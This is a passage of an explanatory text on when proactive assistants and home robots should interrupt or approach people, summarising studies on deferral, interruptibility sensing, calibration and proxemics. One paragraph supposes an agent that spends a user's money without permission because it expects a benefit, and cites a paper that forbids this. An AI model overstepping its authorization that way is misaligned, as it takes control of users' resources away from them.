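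### Waiting with a deadline

A system that holds a message until the person is free may wait too long. Bounded deferral sets a maximum delay, after which the system delivers the message even if the person is still busy. This limits how much people have to trust the system with important messages.

Achloptas and Horvitz, in *Principles of Bounded Deferral for Balancing Information Awareness with Interruption*, work out how long the maximum should be. Let c be the cost of interrupting a busy person, f(t) the value lost by delaying a message for time t, and g(t) the probability that the person is still busy at time t. If interrupting a free person costs nothing, the expected cost of setting the deadline at t is

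W(t) = (c + f(t)) × g(t) + ∫₀ᵗ −g′(s) f(s) ds

The first term covers the case where the person stays busy until the deadline and suffers both the interruption and the full delay. The integral covers the cases where they become free earlier, at some time s, and suffer only the delay up to then.

In the simplest case, a busy person becomes free at a constant rate λ, and interrupting them costs c. Waiting loses value at the rate f′(t), but gives a chance of avoiding the interruption that is worth λc per unit of time. The system should keep waiting as long as f′(t) is less than λc. If an interruption costs 60 cents and busy spells last two minutes on average, λ is 0.5 per minute and λc is 30 cents a minute. The system should then hold a message that steadily loses 5 cents a minute until the person is free, however long that takes, but immediately send one that steadily loses 50 cents a minute.

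Neither of these messages needs a deadline. When busy spells end at a constant rate, a deadline is useful only if each further minute of delay costs more than the last. Delaying a reminder about a meeting, for example, costs almost nothing at first and then a great deal as the meeting approaches. The system should hold the reminder until delay costs 30 cents a minute and then interrupt, provided that this costs less on average than waiting indefinitely. Achloptas and Horvitz assume that the system calculates this once, when the message arrives. In practice it could recalculate as it learned more, for example if people who have been busy for a long time are likely to stay busy.

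How much bounded deferral helps depends on how long people stay busy. In *Balancing Awareness and Interruption*, Horvitz, Apacible and Subramani examined three working days of computer records from 113 Microsoft employees. The employees had set their own rules for when they counted as busy, which could use the program they were in and whether a microphone picked up conversation. The 4,803 busy spells lasted 43 seconds on average, with a standard deviation of 52 seconds, and most ended within a minute or two.

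Horvitz and colleagues say that messages would wait less than these figures suggest, because many would arrive partway through a spell. But a message is also more likely to arrive during a long spell than a short one. If messages arrive at random, their average wait is (mean² + standard deviation²) / (2 × mean), or about 53 seconds here. That is longer than the average spell but still short enough for most email.

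They also calculated how deferral would have affected a week of email alerts for two employees. With a maximum delay of four minutes, alerts at busy times would have fallen from 20 to 4 for one employee and from 80 to none for the other. These calculations come from logs, so they can't show whether the two would have felt less disturbed. Both were also office workers at their desks. Two people talking on a sofa may stay busy for an hour, so a robot that waits at most four minutes would interrupt them almost every time.

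### Who chooses the numbers

How well a threshold works depends on the utilities behind it. LookOut came with default utilities, and users could change them or set its two thresholds directly. Setting a threshold is easier, but it still implies a judgement about how bad each kind of mistake is. Someone who sets the threshold for acting instead of doing nothing at 0.8 has in effect decided that a false alarm is four times as bad as a miss, though few people would realise it. Users are also likely to set the threshold too high, because they never see most of the misses.

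Another method is to ask people how much they would pay to avoid a particular alert in a particular situation, and how much to avoid a delay. Achloptas and Horvitz draw on research in which two employees put a dollar value on high, medium and low costs of interruption, then watched videos of themselves at work and labelled each period with one of these levels. This method puts interruption and delay on one scale, but it takes a lot of effort, and people may be bad at predicting what bothers them. McFarlane's players, for example, couldn't predict how well they would handle interruptions. Later systems have tried to learn these costs from sensors and past behaviour instead.

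Putting everything on one scale also means that a large enough benefit can justify anything. An agent that expects to save its user $300 could calculate that it is worth spending their money without permission. *Proactive Service Agents* (2026), which extends Horvitz's comparison to language-model agents, therefore treats authorization as a fixed limit that no expected benefit can override. It also caps the probability of a severe loss. The agent then uses expected utility to choose among the remaining actions.

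### When the probability is wrong

The rule also requires the agent's probability estimates to be well calibrated. For example, people should want help in about 80% of the cases where the agent estimates a 0.8 chance that they do.

Small errors near a threshold do little harm, since the options on either side are almost equally good there. Overconfidence does more harm. Suppose an agent with the utilities in the tables above estimates a 0.8 probability that people want help in situations where they want it only half the time. It will act, because 0.8 is above the 0.77 threshold for acting, for an average utility of 0.60. Asking would have averaged 0.78, and even doing nothing would have averaged 0.65.

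Designers can often correct overconfidence after training. *Do Proactive Agents Need an LLM to Decide When to Act?* (2026) divides the log-odds of each estimate by about 3.27, which lowers an estimate of 0.9 to about 0.66. With the thresholds above, the agent would then ask instead of acting. But the correction leaves an estimate of 0.5 unchanged, and the agent in that study used a single threshold of 0.5, so its decisions would stay the same. Calibration therefore matters most when false alarms are much worse than misses, or the reverse, or when the agent has to choose between asking and acting.

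An agent can have difficulty detecting its own overconfidence. The Lumière experts thought their bad advice was working because people followed it. A system that counts every accepted offer as a correct guess could make the same mistake and become more confident as it misleads people further.

### What one decision does to the next

The threshold doesn't account for how one decision affects later ones. A false alarm today can make the user less likely to read a useful message tomorrow. A designer could add that loss to the penalty for a false alarm. If the loss is 0.3 in the first example, the penalty rises from 0.7 to 1.0 and the threshold from 0.54 to about 0.63.

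A fixed penalty for each message is only a rough correction, because the harm depends on what else the person has received. Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, distinguish two reasons doctors might ignore warnings. They may have too much to deal with at once, or they may become desensitized to a warning they have seen many times. In the first case the penalty should rise on busy days, and in the second it should rise each time the agent repeats itself. The penalty may also need to reflect harm to other messages, because fatigue with one type of warning may make doctors respond less to other types, as *Clinical Decision Support Systems for Drug Allergy Checking* notes. The same review cites a study of two medical centres where doctors overrode 83.3% of drug-allergy warnings in 2004 and 87.6% in 2013. The increase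 is consistent with growing fatigue but, like other override rates, doesn't prove it.

A user will also trust an assistant less if it says nothing when the bath is overflowing, which lowers the threshold for speaking up. An assistant that rarely offers help also has few chances to learn which offers people would accept. LookOut partly avoided this problem because its users could always open the calendar themselves. Each time they did so soon after reading an email, LookOut saved that email as an example of one that called for help, whether or not it had offered any.

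## How can a system learn when a person can be interrupted?

The decision rule depends on how likely a person is to be busy and how much an interruption would disrupt them. Interruptibility means how little an interruption would disrupt a person at a given moment. Sensors can't measure it directly, so a system has to infer it from signals such as typing, voices, a closed door or a meeting in the calendar. To learn which signals matter, the system also needs labels, which record how interruptible the person was at particular moments and usually come from the person. A learning program finds patterns that connect the signals with the labels and builds a model from them. The model uses new signals to estimate how likely the person is to be busy, and the system uses that estimate to calculate how disruptive an interruption would be.

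### From a probability to a price

The expected cost of interruption (ECI) adds up, over all the states a person might be in, the probability of each state multiplied by the cost of interrupting them in it:

ECI = Σᵢ p(stateᵢ | signals) × cost(stateᵢ)

Here p(stateᵢ | signals) is the probability that the person is in state i, given what the sensors have picked up.

In an example from Horvitz, Koch and Apacible's *BusyBody* (2004), a user sets the cost of an alert at $1 when busy and nothing when free. If the system estimates from its signals a 0.3 probability that the user is busy, the expected cost of interruption (ECI) is 0.3 × $1 + 0.7 × $0 = $0.30. If a microphone then picks up the user's voice and the probability rises to 0.9, the ECI rises to $0.90. The system should send an alert worth $0.50 when the ECI is $0.30 and hold it when the ECI is $0.90.

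The dollar figures are what the user says they would pay to avoid the alert in each state. Economists call this willingness to pay, and analysts of medical decisions have long used it. Horvitz and Apacible's *Learning and Reasoning about Interruption* (2003) found that users were comfortable giving such figures. Users can also price each kind of alert separately. In one of the paper's examples, a telephone call was the most expensive interruption and a small silent picture on the screen the cheapest. A small alert with a chime cost more than a large one without, so the sound mattered more than the size. If the busy user would pay only 10 cents to avoid the small silent picture, its ECI at a 0.9 probability that the user is busy is 9 cents, and the system could show the 50-cent message that way without waiting.

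Willingness to pay to avoid interruptions is a better measure of how much they bother one person than of how much they bother a household. A dollar usually means less to someone with more money, so a robot that added up the amounts everyone would pay would tend to protect the richest person from interruptions.

### Learning from videos of people at work

Horvitz and Apacible built a tool called the Interruption Workbench to collect signals and labels. It recorded which program a person was using, whether they were typing and how often they switched windows. It also checked their calendar, detected conversation and used a camera to tell whether they were looking at the screen. Another camera filmed over their shoulder so that they could later mark when the disruption from an interruption would have changed between low, medium and high. The tool then split the recording into two-second cases,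 each with its signals and a label.

One subject's five hours of recordings gave 9,384 cases. Horvitz and Apacible trained a model on a random 85% of them and tested it on the rest. The table shows the share of test cases in which the model chose the right cost level, for this subject and for another with 8,048 cases.

| Signals the model could use | Subject 1 | Subject 2 |
|---|---|---|
| All of them | 73% | 64% |
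| Computer activity and calendar, without camera or microphone | 69% | 63% |
| Computer activity only | 64% | 60% |
| Camera, microphone and calendar, without computer activity | 57% | 58% |
| None (always guessing the commonest level) | 53% | 37% |

Removing the camera and microphone lowered accuracy by four points for one subject and one point for the other. That is encouraging for people who don't want either device in their office, but a camera would presumably matter more in a living room, where there is no typing to detect.

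The test was probably too easy. Subject 1's level changed only 202 times in five hours, so it stayed the same for about a minute and a half on average, or about 46 cases in a row. Because the data was split at random, most test cases had a nearly identical case in the training data from two seconds earlier or later. The model might do worse on data from a new day.

The model did worse on a new person. When trained on subject 1, it was right in 28% of subject 2's cases, and when trained on subject 2, it was right in 32% of subject 1's. Always guessing the most common level would have done better in both tests. A model trained on both subjects and a third person scored 55% and 66%. A new assistant should therefore start with data from many people.

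The tool also trained models to forecast how soon the person could next be interrupted with little disruption. An agent needs this forecast when it weighs how much value a message would lose by waiting against the chance that a better moment will come soon.

### Asking people as they work

Labelling hours of video is tedious. BusyBody, a later program from the same laboratory, instead asked users for labels during the working day. From time to time, a small window appeared with a soft harp strum and two buttons, "Busy" and "Not Busy". It disappeared after a minute if nobody answered. Users could set how many times an hour it appeared or pause it for a day. Four employees ran the program for several weeks.

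| Participant | Training cases | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Program manager | 2,365 | 0.87 |
| Leader of a software team | 789 | 0.70 |
| Software developer | 1,449 | 0.85 |
| Software developer | 470 | 0.71 |

The two people with the most cases had the most accurate models, but four people are too few to show that the extra data was the reason. Horvitz and colleagues also don't report how often each person was busy. If the program manager was busy 80% of the time, a program that always predicted "busy" would have scored 0.80, and the model would have added little.

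The most informative signal for the program manager was the number of different windows visited in the past five minutes. For the other three, it was the program they were using. In interviews, all four described the prompts as somewhat annoying but seemed to stay friendly towards the system.

The researchers counted people as busy if they ignored a prompt while using the computer or talking. This is often right, but it also counts people as busy when they have time to spare and are just tired of the prompts.

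### What a few sensors in an office can detect

Hudson, Fogarty and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University tested which sensors would be worth building before they built any (*Predicting Human Interruptibility with Sensors*, 2003). A longer paper with the same title (Fogarty, Hudson and colleagues, 2005) draws on 602 hours of recordings from the offices of four university administrators. About twice an hour, a computer prompted them to rate their interruptibility from 1 to 5, where 5 meant "highly non-interruptible". People then went through the recordings of the five minutes before each rating and noted what a sensor might have detected, such as a guest, a telephone call or a hand on the mouse.

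Models built from these notes distinguished 5s from all other ratings with 82.4% accuracy, compared with 68% for never predicting a 5. The 30 most informative measures all involved talking or the telephone.

The researchers also asked 40 people, mostly students, to judge from short clips whether they could interrupt the administrators. These observers were right 76.9% of the time on the same question, and the more confident ones did no better. In half of all cases they rated the administrators as more interruptible than the administrators rated themselves, and in 19% as less interruptible. Fogarty and colleagues suggest that people who want to interrupt somebody tend to see them as available. A system that learned from bystanders' judgements instead of the person's own would have the same bias.

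Fogarty, Hudson and Lai's *Examining the Robustness of Sensor-Based Statistical Models of Human Interruptibility* (2004) used real sensors instead of the notes. Ten employees of a corporate laboratory worked with a microphone, motion detectors, and switches on the door and telephone, while software logged their computer activity. The model was 79.5% accurate, compared with 70.1% for never predicting a 5, the rating for the worst times to interrupt. But it recognized only 135 of the 292 moments that people had rated 5, and wrongly labeled 43 others as 5s. An assistant that relied on it would have treated more than half of the worst moments as acceptable times to interrupt. The model's overall accuracy could still be high because such moments made up only 30% of the data. Designers who think interrupting at a bad time is much worse than delaying a message could lower the probability at which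 the system treats someone as busy, though this would delay more messages.

The best signals depended on the job. A telephone off the hook was the strongest sign that a manager was busy. For researchers, the strongest sign was talking, followed by mouse movements inside programming software. Three interns shared offices, where a voice might belong to somebody else, and their model measured talking over half an hour instead of five minutes or less. Data from the managers still helped predict the researchers' answers until the model had enough data from the researchers themselves.

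Later work, such as *Examining Task Engagement in Sensor-Based Statistical Models of Human Interruptibility* by Fogarty, Ko and colleagues, looked more closely at people absorbed in solitary tasks. Software can now respond directly to signs of this absorption. The coding assistant in *Pre-Filtering Code Suggestions using Developer Behavioral Telemetry to Optimize LLM-Assisted Programming* (2025) withholds suggestions when a programmer is typing fast, making many corrections or running into many errors.

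### When residents welcomed a speaker that spoke first

People at home move around, share rooms and do many things that no computer logs. For *Hello There! Is Now a Good Time to Talk?* (2020), Cha, Kim and colleagues put a home-made smart speaker in 20 two-student university dormitory rooms in South Korea. For a week, it asked the residents whether it was a good time to talk, either at random times or when its camera detected movement. Residents answered yes or no and said what they were doing. The researchers had told them to imagine a useful conversation that needed a decision, such as choosing which groceries to reorder.

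Residents said yes to 53% of the 3,500 questions that the researchers analysed. What they were doing made a great difference.

| Activity | Said yes |
|---|---|
| Returning from outside the building | 98% |
| Using the internet or a smartphone | 92% |
| Resting | 85% |
| Doing chores | 85% |
| Watching videos | 72% |
| Eating | 60% |
| Talking face to face | 40% |
| Leaving the building | 37% |
| Playing a video game | 36% |
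| Working or studying | 21% |
| Preparing to sleep | 11% |

People said yes 82% of the time when the speaker asked as they moved from one activity to another, compared with 51% when it asked at random moments. Students who were just about to start studying said yes in 30 of 41 cases, but when the speaker asked students at random while they were working or studying, they said yes only 18% of the time. This fits the laboratory finding that interruptions are less disruptive between tasks.

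People on their way out were an exception, because they were often in a hurry and some would have had to turn back to finish the conversation. But a reminder to take an umbrella is most useful as someone leaves. The 37% figure is for a conversation of several turns, and people might be more receptive to a few words at the door. Because a message can matter most when people least want to talk, a speaker has to weigh the disruption against the value of the message.

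Whether residents had company mattered less than what they were doing. They said yes to being interrupted 55% of the time when alone and 50% when their roommate was there. But some said no to avoid disturbing their roommate, since a speaker interrupts everyone within earshot. Even when roommates were doing something together, their answers differed on seven of 49 occasions. In one case, a student who was out of a computer game was free to talk while the other was still playing. A system deciding whether to speak aloud should therefore consider how much it is likely to disturb each person in the room.

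The participants were students in single rooms, and the speaker never delivered any of the services it asked them to imagine. Families with small children would probably give different answers. A home assistant could reasonably start with these activities, but recognizing them is hard. The residents told the researchers what they were doing, while the speaker could detect little more than movement.

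### When learning itself interrupts

Asking people whether they are busy also interrupts them. One intern in the 2004 office study found the prompts so annoying that she asked the researchers to remove the sensors early.

Kapoor and Horvitz (2008), in *Experience Sampling for Building Predictive User Models*, compared four versions of BusyBody that differed in how they chose when to ask. One asked at random times. Another asked whenever the model's prediction was uncertain, with a probability of "busy" between 0.25 and 0.75. A third asked only when the expected savings from preventing later mistakes exceeded the expected cost of the interruption, which was set at $2 for a busy person and $1 for a free one. At a 0.5 probability of "busy", the expected savings therefore had to exceed $1.50. The last version made the same calculation but could also set old answers aside and bring them back when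 they became relevant again, for example when someone took a laptop home from the office.

Thirty-seven employees each used one version for two weeks.

| When the program asked | Questions a day | Answered "busy" | Accuracy | Annoyance (1 to 10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 21.4 | 73% | 66% | 7.4 |
| When unsure | 19.7 | 64% | 63% | 6.4 |
| When worth the cost | 16.2 | 63% | 71% | 6.2 |
| When worth the cost, setting old answers aside | 4.7 | 47% | 70% | 4.9 |

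The last version asked less than a quarter as many questions as the random one, with no loss of accuracy. It also asked almost no questions after the first week. Its users were less annoyed, even though everyone received another two random questions an hour to test the models.

The models were less impressive. People in the random group answered "busy" 73% of the time, so always guessing "busy" would probably have been more accurate than that group's models, which were right 66% of the time. The accuracy figures include predictions from the first days, when the models had little data to learn from. But each group had only nine or ten people, and the study gives better evidence about how to reduce questions than about how well the models worked.

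Of the 36 people who answered a survey afterwards, 22 thought the training would be worthwhile if the system then reduced interruptions, but 24 preferred that it stop asking after a few days.

A system can also ask about a fact that affects many later decisions. In Horvitz, Koch and colleagues' *Bayesphone* (2005), a desktop computer estimated whether a mobile phone's owner would go to a meeting in their calendar and how much a call would disturb them there. It worked out in advance which calls the phone should let through and whether the phone should first ask the owner about the meeting. Suppose the owner has a 0.6 chance of attending, each call that rings would cost $5 in the meeting and 50 cents elsewhere, and the computer predicts two calls that would each cost $2 if sent to voicemail. Without asking, the expected cost of letting each call ring is 0.6 × $5 + 0.4 × $0.50 = $3.20, so the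 phone should send both to voicemail, at a total cost of $4. If it asks beforehand, it can let both calls ring when the owner isn't going, which lowers the expected total to 0.6 × $4 + 0.4 × $1 = $2.80. The phone should therefore ask only if the question costs the owner less than the $1.20 it saves.

### Learning from corrections

A system can also learn from corrections it didn't ask for. *Tap-to-Adapt* (He et al., 2026) used taps on a screen to teach a voice assistant when to reply. Every 0.2 seconds, a model used the last 15 seconds of sound to estimate the probability that the user expected an answer, and the assistant spoke if the probability was above 0.5. If it stayed silent when the user wanted a reply, a tap made it speak and gave the model an example of a good moment to speak. If it spoke at the wrong time, a tap stopped it and gave the model an example of a bad moment. The model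 learned from each example as it arrived, giving more weight to recent ones.

Twenty people talked to the assistant for 80 minutes each. They regularly broke off to chat with the experimenter, so the assistant also had to learn to keep out of conversations between people. The taps gave 2,478 labelled examples, and people tapped less often as the session went on.

This was partly because the people adapted too. They changed how fast they spoke and how long they paused, and some stopped talking when the assistant cut in too early, or waited patiently when it was late. Fewer corrections can therefore mean either that the assistant has improved or that its user has learned to put up with it. He and colleagues later added thousands of examples by assuming that a reply was welcome if nobody stopped it, and that the assistant was usually right when it stayed silent. Both assumptions treat users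 who patiently put up with a mistake as if they approved of it.

### What an agent can't learn from staying silent

An agent that offers help can see whether the person accepts, but if it stays silent, it rarely finds out how valuable its help would have been. The person may carry on with what they were doing whether the offer would have delighted or infuriated them.

An agent that learns only from responses to its offers will tend to become too quiet, because underestimating how often people want help is much harder to correct than overestimating it. Suppose an assistant offers recipes to people unpacking their shopping if it thinks the chance that they want one is above 0.54. If it starts with an estimate of 0.7 and the true figure is 0.3, people will refuse about seven of its first ten offers, and it can lower the estimate. If it starts with 0.3 and the true figure is 0.7, it will never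 make an offer, so it will never discover the mistake.

User ratings have the same gap. *ProAgent* (2025) tested a sensor-driven assistant with 20 participants, and more than 85% agreed that its help came at appropriate moments. They were rating the help they got, so their answers don't show how often the assistant stayed silent when they needed something. Nine in ten had never used a proactive assistant before and may not have known what to expect.

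To count missed opportunities to help, someone has to label whether the person needed help at moments when no assistant spoke. *ProAgentBench* (2026) turns records of people's computer use into yes-or-no questions about whether they need help now. Its scoring penalizes both missed opportunities and unnecessary interruptions, so it depends on those labels being correct.

Later behaviour can supply some of those answers. LookOut learned from users who opened their calendars themselves, and *Deep Personalization* (2026) extends the idea to general computer work. A language model reviews a record of what someone did and finds the earliest moment when an assistant could have recognized a need and had good reason to interrupt. If the person later asked ChatGPT for help, that counts as evidence that they needed it earlier. To guard against hindsight, the model must justify its choice by what was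 observable at the time. The method will still miss needs that people never acted on, for example because they didn't know about a price drop.

*After Talking with 1,000 Personas* (2026) gets its training data from simulated people instead. A simulation can supply a response at every moment, including those when a real assistant would have stayed silent. But any irritation is simulated too, so the labels are only as good as the simulation's model of how people react.

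### Randomising the prompts

Researchers in mobile health, who design phone apps that encourage people to exercise or take medicine, measure the effect of prompts with micro-randomised trials. These trials repeatedly randomise whether the same person gets a prompt at a given moment, whereas an ordinary trial randomises only once whether a person gets a treatment. An app might choose at random five times a day whether to suggest a walk, which gives 210 decisions per person over six weeks.

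The phone counts the person's steps for half an hour after each decision to send or withhold a suggestion. If people average 300 steps after a suggestion and 250 after none, a suggestion adds about 50 steps. Researchers can compare these averages separately for mornings and evenings, or for the first week and the last, to see when suggestions work best and whether people begin to ignore them. They leave out moments when a suggestion would be unsafe, such as while the person is driving.

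The app has to record how likely it was to send each prompt. Suppose it sends one on 80% of mornings and 20% of evenings, and people take 400 steps in the morning and 200 in the evening whether or not they get a prompt. Over 100 mornings and 100 evenings, the average after a prompt is (80 × 400 + 20 × 200) / 100 = 360 steps. The average without one is (20 × 400 + 80 × 200) / 100 = 240 steps. The prompts seem to add 120 steps but have no effect. Weighting each result by 1 divided by the probability of the app's choice, to prompt or not, corrects this. A prompted morning then counts 1 / 0.8 = 1.25 times and a prompted evening 1 / 0.2 = 5 times, so mornings and evenings have equal total weight and both averages come to 300.

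A home assistant could do something similar by occasionally making an offer when its estimate is slightly below the level it normally requires. The recipe assistant would then discover that people wanted its suggestions. This method suits small offers better than loud announcements, because it interrupts people when the system expects them not to want an interruption. An assistant also shouldn't randomly withhold urgent warnings, such as one about a gas leak.

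Randomisation also works best when the system can measure the outcome without asking the person. A phone can count steps whether or not it sent a prompt, but it can't measure how glad someone was to finish a conversation undisturbed. Designers who want to use these estimates as a reward for an agent have the same problem.

### The price of sensing

Signals that show whether someone is busy usually reveal much more about them. BusyBody logged window titles, file names, web addresses, the user's location and whether they were speaking. Such logs form a record of when the person works, rests and talks, which a suspicious employer might also want.

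Designers can often collect less data about people. The microphone software in the 2004 office study stored the times when noise began and ended, but no sound. A switch on a door can show only whether the door is open, ajar or closed, so nobody can misuse it to record a conversation. When Fogarty and colleagues left out the microphone, accuracy fell from 87.7% to 81.6% for managers and from 81.1% to 78.9% for researchers, and didn't change for interns. Sensible designers would start with the least intrusive sensors and add others only if they improved predictions enough to justify the extra intrusion. They could also let the system keep its records on the user's computer, as BusyBody allowed.

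A sensor in a home also picks up people who never chose to have it there. Cha and colleagues got consent from both roommates. Their speaker took blurred grey pictures three seconds apart and saved only the outlines of what had changed, but it also recorded a minute of sound after each question and uploaded it to the researchers. In the administrators' offices, signs warned guests about the recording, pressing the space bar stopped it for half an hour, and the administrators could have past recordings destroyed. A visitor confiding in a friend may not know that a robot in the hallway is listening for a pause. Keeping the data inside the house won't protect the visitor from the other people who live there.

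## How close may a robot come to a person?

A silent robot can disturb people just by where it stands. If the laundry robot goes into the living room, it still has to choose how close to the sofa to drive and from which side. Proxemics is the study of the distances people keep from one another, and roboticists now also study the distances people keep from robots.

The anthropologist Edward Hall coined the term "proxemics" in the 1960s. He watched pairs of North Americans and divided the space around a person into zones, each suited to a different kind of relationship. Later researchers assigned exact distances to the zones. The table shows a version for northern Europeans that robot researchers often use.

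| Zone | Distance | Who comes this close |
|---|---|---|
| Close intimate | 0 to 15 cm | Lovers or close friends, touching |
| Intimate | 15 to 45 cm | Lovers or close friends |
| Personal | 45 cm to 1.2 m | Friends in conversation |
| Social | 1.2 to 3.6 m | Other people in conversation |
| Public | Over 3.6 m | A speaker and an audience |

These boundaries are approximate, because Hall estimated distances by eye, in units such as arm's lengths. Syrdal, Koay and colleagues (2007), in *A personalized robot companion?*, point out that other researchers have had trouble reproducing his measurements. Their paper puts the outer edge of the personal zone at 1.5 m instead of 1.2 m. Distances between people vary with culture, status, gender and how well the people know each other. It wasn't obvious which row of the table a robot belonged in, since it is neither a friend nor a stranger.

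### Saying "stop" to a robot

In most experiments, a person and a robot approach each other until the person feels they are close enough. A group at the University of Hertfordshire in England ran many of the early ones. *The Influence of Subjects' Personality Traits on Personal Spatial Zones* (Walters, Dautenhahn and colleagues, 2005) describes a test of 28 adults in a conference room furnished like a living room. Two hidden operators drove the robot, a wheeled PeopleBot 1.1 m tall with a camera and a simple lifting arm.

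Each person walked towards the robot as far as they felt comfortable, then as close as they physically could, and then back to a comfortable distance. They did all of this twice. Then the robot drove towards them at about a metre a second until they said "Stop". The researchers estimated the distances to the nearest 25 cm from video, using marks on the floor.

Walters and colleagues had expected people to keep the same distance from the robot as they would from a person in conversation. About 60% did, but the other 40% walked up to within 45 cm of it, a distance Hall reserved for lovers and close friends. When the robot approached, 38% let it come to 50 cm, where its safety system stopped it. Few of these people wanted the robot as a friend. Walters and colleagues suggest that they weren't treating it as a social being, and so felt no more awkward near it than they would near a wardrobe.

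Rounding distances to the nearest 25 cm is coarse when the intimate zone ends at 45 cm, so some people may have been assigned to the wrong zone. The safety system also made it impossible to tell how close the 38% would have let the robot come. In later trials the group gave people a button to press when the robot was near enough, measured the distance with the robot's laser, and let the robot come within 12 cm.

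### Bringing the remote control

People also care which direction a robot comes from. In *How May I Serve You?* (2006), Dautenhahn, Walters and colleagues asked volunteers to imagine that they had come home tired, sat down in an armchair and sent the robot for the television remote. The robot brought it in a small basket, from the front, the left and the right in varying order. It drove itself at no more than 40 cm a second and stopped about 50 cm away. Most volunteers took part at a conference, with spectators watching, and another 15 did so later under laboratory conditions.

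In the combined data, 13% of people preferred the robot to approach from the front, compared with 28% for the left and 59% for the right, and 80% liked the front least. Comfort averaged 2.4 out of 5 from the front, 3.8 from the left and 4.2 from the right. The researchers had expected the front to be preferred, because people could watch the robot the whole way. People called the frontal approach threatening, aggressive or intimidating. One complained that the robot was always looking at them, and another worried that it would run into them.

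The 15 people in the laboratory also rated where the robot stopped.

| Direction | Too close | About right | Too far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Front | 8 | 4 | 3 |
| Left | 0 | 12 | 3 |
| Right | 0 | 9 | 6 |

The robot's safety limit was the same in every direction, yet only the frontal approach seemed too close to anyone. People who found the robot too far away when it came from the front had usually stretched out their legs, so it stopped at their feet and they had to lean forward to reach the basket. Some of the dislike of the frontal approach may therefore have come from having to reach rather than from feeling threatened. Dautenhahn and colleagues warn that a robot with a longer arm might produce very different results.

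Dautenhahn and colleagues recommend that a robot that doesn't know someone's preference avoid approaching from the front and, if convenient, come from the right. Choosing the wrong side should do little harm. Approaching from behind is a poor alternative, since Neggers, Cuijpers and colleagues (2021) found that people are uncomfortable when a robot passes behind them. Dautenhahn and colleagues also built these preferences into software that plans a robot's path.

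### Adding up the centimetres

In 2009 the Hertfordshire group turned its results into a simple method for calculating where a robot should stop. Most of the figures came from trials in 2006 with 33 staff and students, in an ordinary home that the university kept for experiments. The robot approached each person 12 times, half from the front and half from the front right. In some trials, it came up and turned away, as if the person were an obstacle. In others, the person practised spoken commands or looked for a cube under three cups on the robot's tray.

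Each person met only one of four robots, which were either short or tall and looked either mechanical or "humanoid". The humanoid ones had a plain metal head and two metal arms, but were still clearly robots.

The average comfortable distance across all conditions was 57 cm. The method starts from this figure and adds or subtracts a few centimetres for each detail the robot has about the situation.

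| Situation | Average distance | Adjustment |
|---|---|---|
| Robot passes by | 60 cm | +4 cm |
| Person speaks to the robot | 60 cm | +3 cm |
| Robot hands over an object | 49 cm | −7 cm |
| Humanoid robot | 62 cm | +3 cm |
| Mechanical-looking robot | 51 cm | −3 cm |
| Approach from the front | 58 cm | +2 cm |
| Approach from the side | 55 cm | −2 cm |

In the group's example, a humanoid robot bringing someone an object should stop 57 + 3 − 7 = 53 cm away. Accounting for an approach from the front would add 2 cm, making the distance 55 cm.

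The adjustments for appearance are smaller than the measured differences. The averages for humanoid and mechanical-looking robots differ by 11 cm, but the adjustments of +3 and −3 differ by only 6 cm. Using the averages directly would give +5 for a humanoid robot, −6 for a mechanical-looking one and −8 for handing over an object. The humanoid robot would then stop at 54 cm, almost the same as before, but a mechanical-looking robot with the same job would stop at 43 cm instead of 47.

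A few centimetres may not matter much, and people probably wouldn't notice them. The comparison between humanoid and mechanical-looking robots also used two groups of only 16 or 17 people. The "hand over" figure comes from people lifting cups on a tray, which may not feel the same as taking a mug from a robot's hand. Adding the adjustments together assumes they don't affect one another, but the researchers already had evidence that some of them do.

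In an older experiment by Stratton and others, people stopped about 51 cm from another person and about 55 cm from a headless tailor's dummy. Both distances are close to the 57 cm average for a robot, so that average doesn't show that people think of the robot as company.

The researchers recommend that a robot missing a piece of information assume whatever would keep it farthest away. Stopping slightly too far away seems respectful, but stopping too close may seem to invade the person's space. People who said they preferred mechanical-looking robots kept all robots about 3 cm farther away than average, while those who preferred humanoid ones let them come about 3 cm closer. A robot that doesn't know which kind of person it is approaching should therefore add 3 cm, so the humanoid robot in the example would stop at 56 cm.

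This is the same reasoning as a high action threshold, which suits cases where a false alarm is worse than a miss. It works well for a robot that is only passing. But when the robot is bringing something, stopping too far away is also a problem, as it was for the people who had to lean out of their armchairs to reach the remote control. For someone with a bad back, an extra 10 cm might be worse than a robot that comes a little too close.

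### Why one distance won't suit everyone

People's preferences differ by far more than these adjustments. In a later Hertfordshire study, seven people chose distances ranging from 32 to 68 cm at their first session. Researchers have therefore looked for traits that would let a robot predict the distance a new person will prefer.

Gender seems to matter mainly for the direction of approach. Among the 33 people in the 2006 trials, Syrdal and colleagues found no reliable overall difference in how close men and women let the robot come. But men let it come closer from the side than from the front, while women let it come equally close from both. In the remote-control experiments, too, 90% of men liked the frontal approach least, compared with 67% of women. Syrdal and colleagues suggest that men may see a frontal approach as more of a territorial threat, though they acknowledge that such differences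 could come from upbringing as well as biology.

The evidence on personality is harder to use. Syrdal and colleagues gave people a questionnaire on five broad traits, and none of the traits predicted distance overall. In half of the approaches, pressing the button stopped the robot or made it turn away, and in the other half it only recorded the person's preference. Extraverts and people who scored low on conscientiousness let the robot come closer when they could control it. With five traits and several conditions to compare, one or two such patterns could easily appear by chance.

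In the 2005 experiment, by contrast, Walters and colleagues found that people who rated themselves as creative, impulsive, active and keen on excitement, a combination they called "proactive", kept farther from the robot. Syrdal and colleagues note that this trait overlaps with extraversion, yet other studies they cite found that extraverts tolerated a close robot better. Because these findings conflict, a personality questionnaire would give little guidance on how close a robot should come.

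Learning each person's preferred distance directly looks more promising. Lehmann, Rojik and Hoffmann (2020), in *Should a small robot have a small personal space?*, had 40 people walk up to a robot in three sessions. The distance typically varied (by standard deviation) by about 5 cm between one person's sessions and by 11 cm between different people. A robot that stored someone's preferred distance would therefore have a fair estimate for next time, at least on the same day and for the same task.

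### Getting used to the robot

Most of these people had only just met the robot. To see what happens later, Koay, Syrdal and colleagues invited 12 of the 33 back for *Living with Robots* (2007), for a total of eight sessions over five weeks. Between measurements, people guided the robot to an object by calling "hotter" or "colder", watched television while it interrupted them with food and drinks, and could open a door for it.

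The average comfortable distance was 56.5 cm in the first week, 57.0 cm in the second and 51.4 cm in the fifth. With so few people, the drop fell just short of statistical significance. The difference between humanoid and mechanical-looking robots also shrank. By the fifth week people let the robot come slightly closer from the front than from the side, the reverse of what they had done at first. A robot that always kept its first-day distance might come to seem needlessly stiff.

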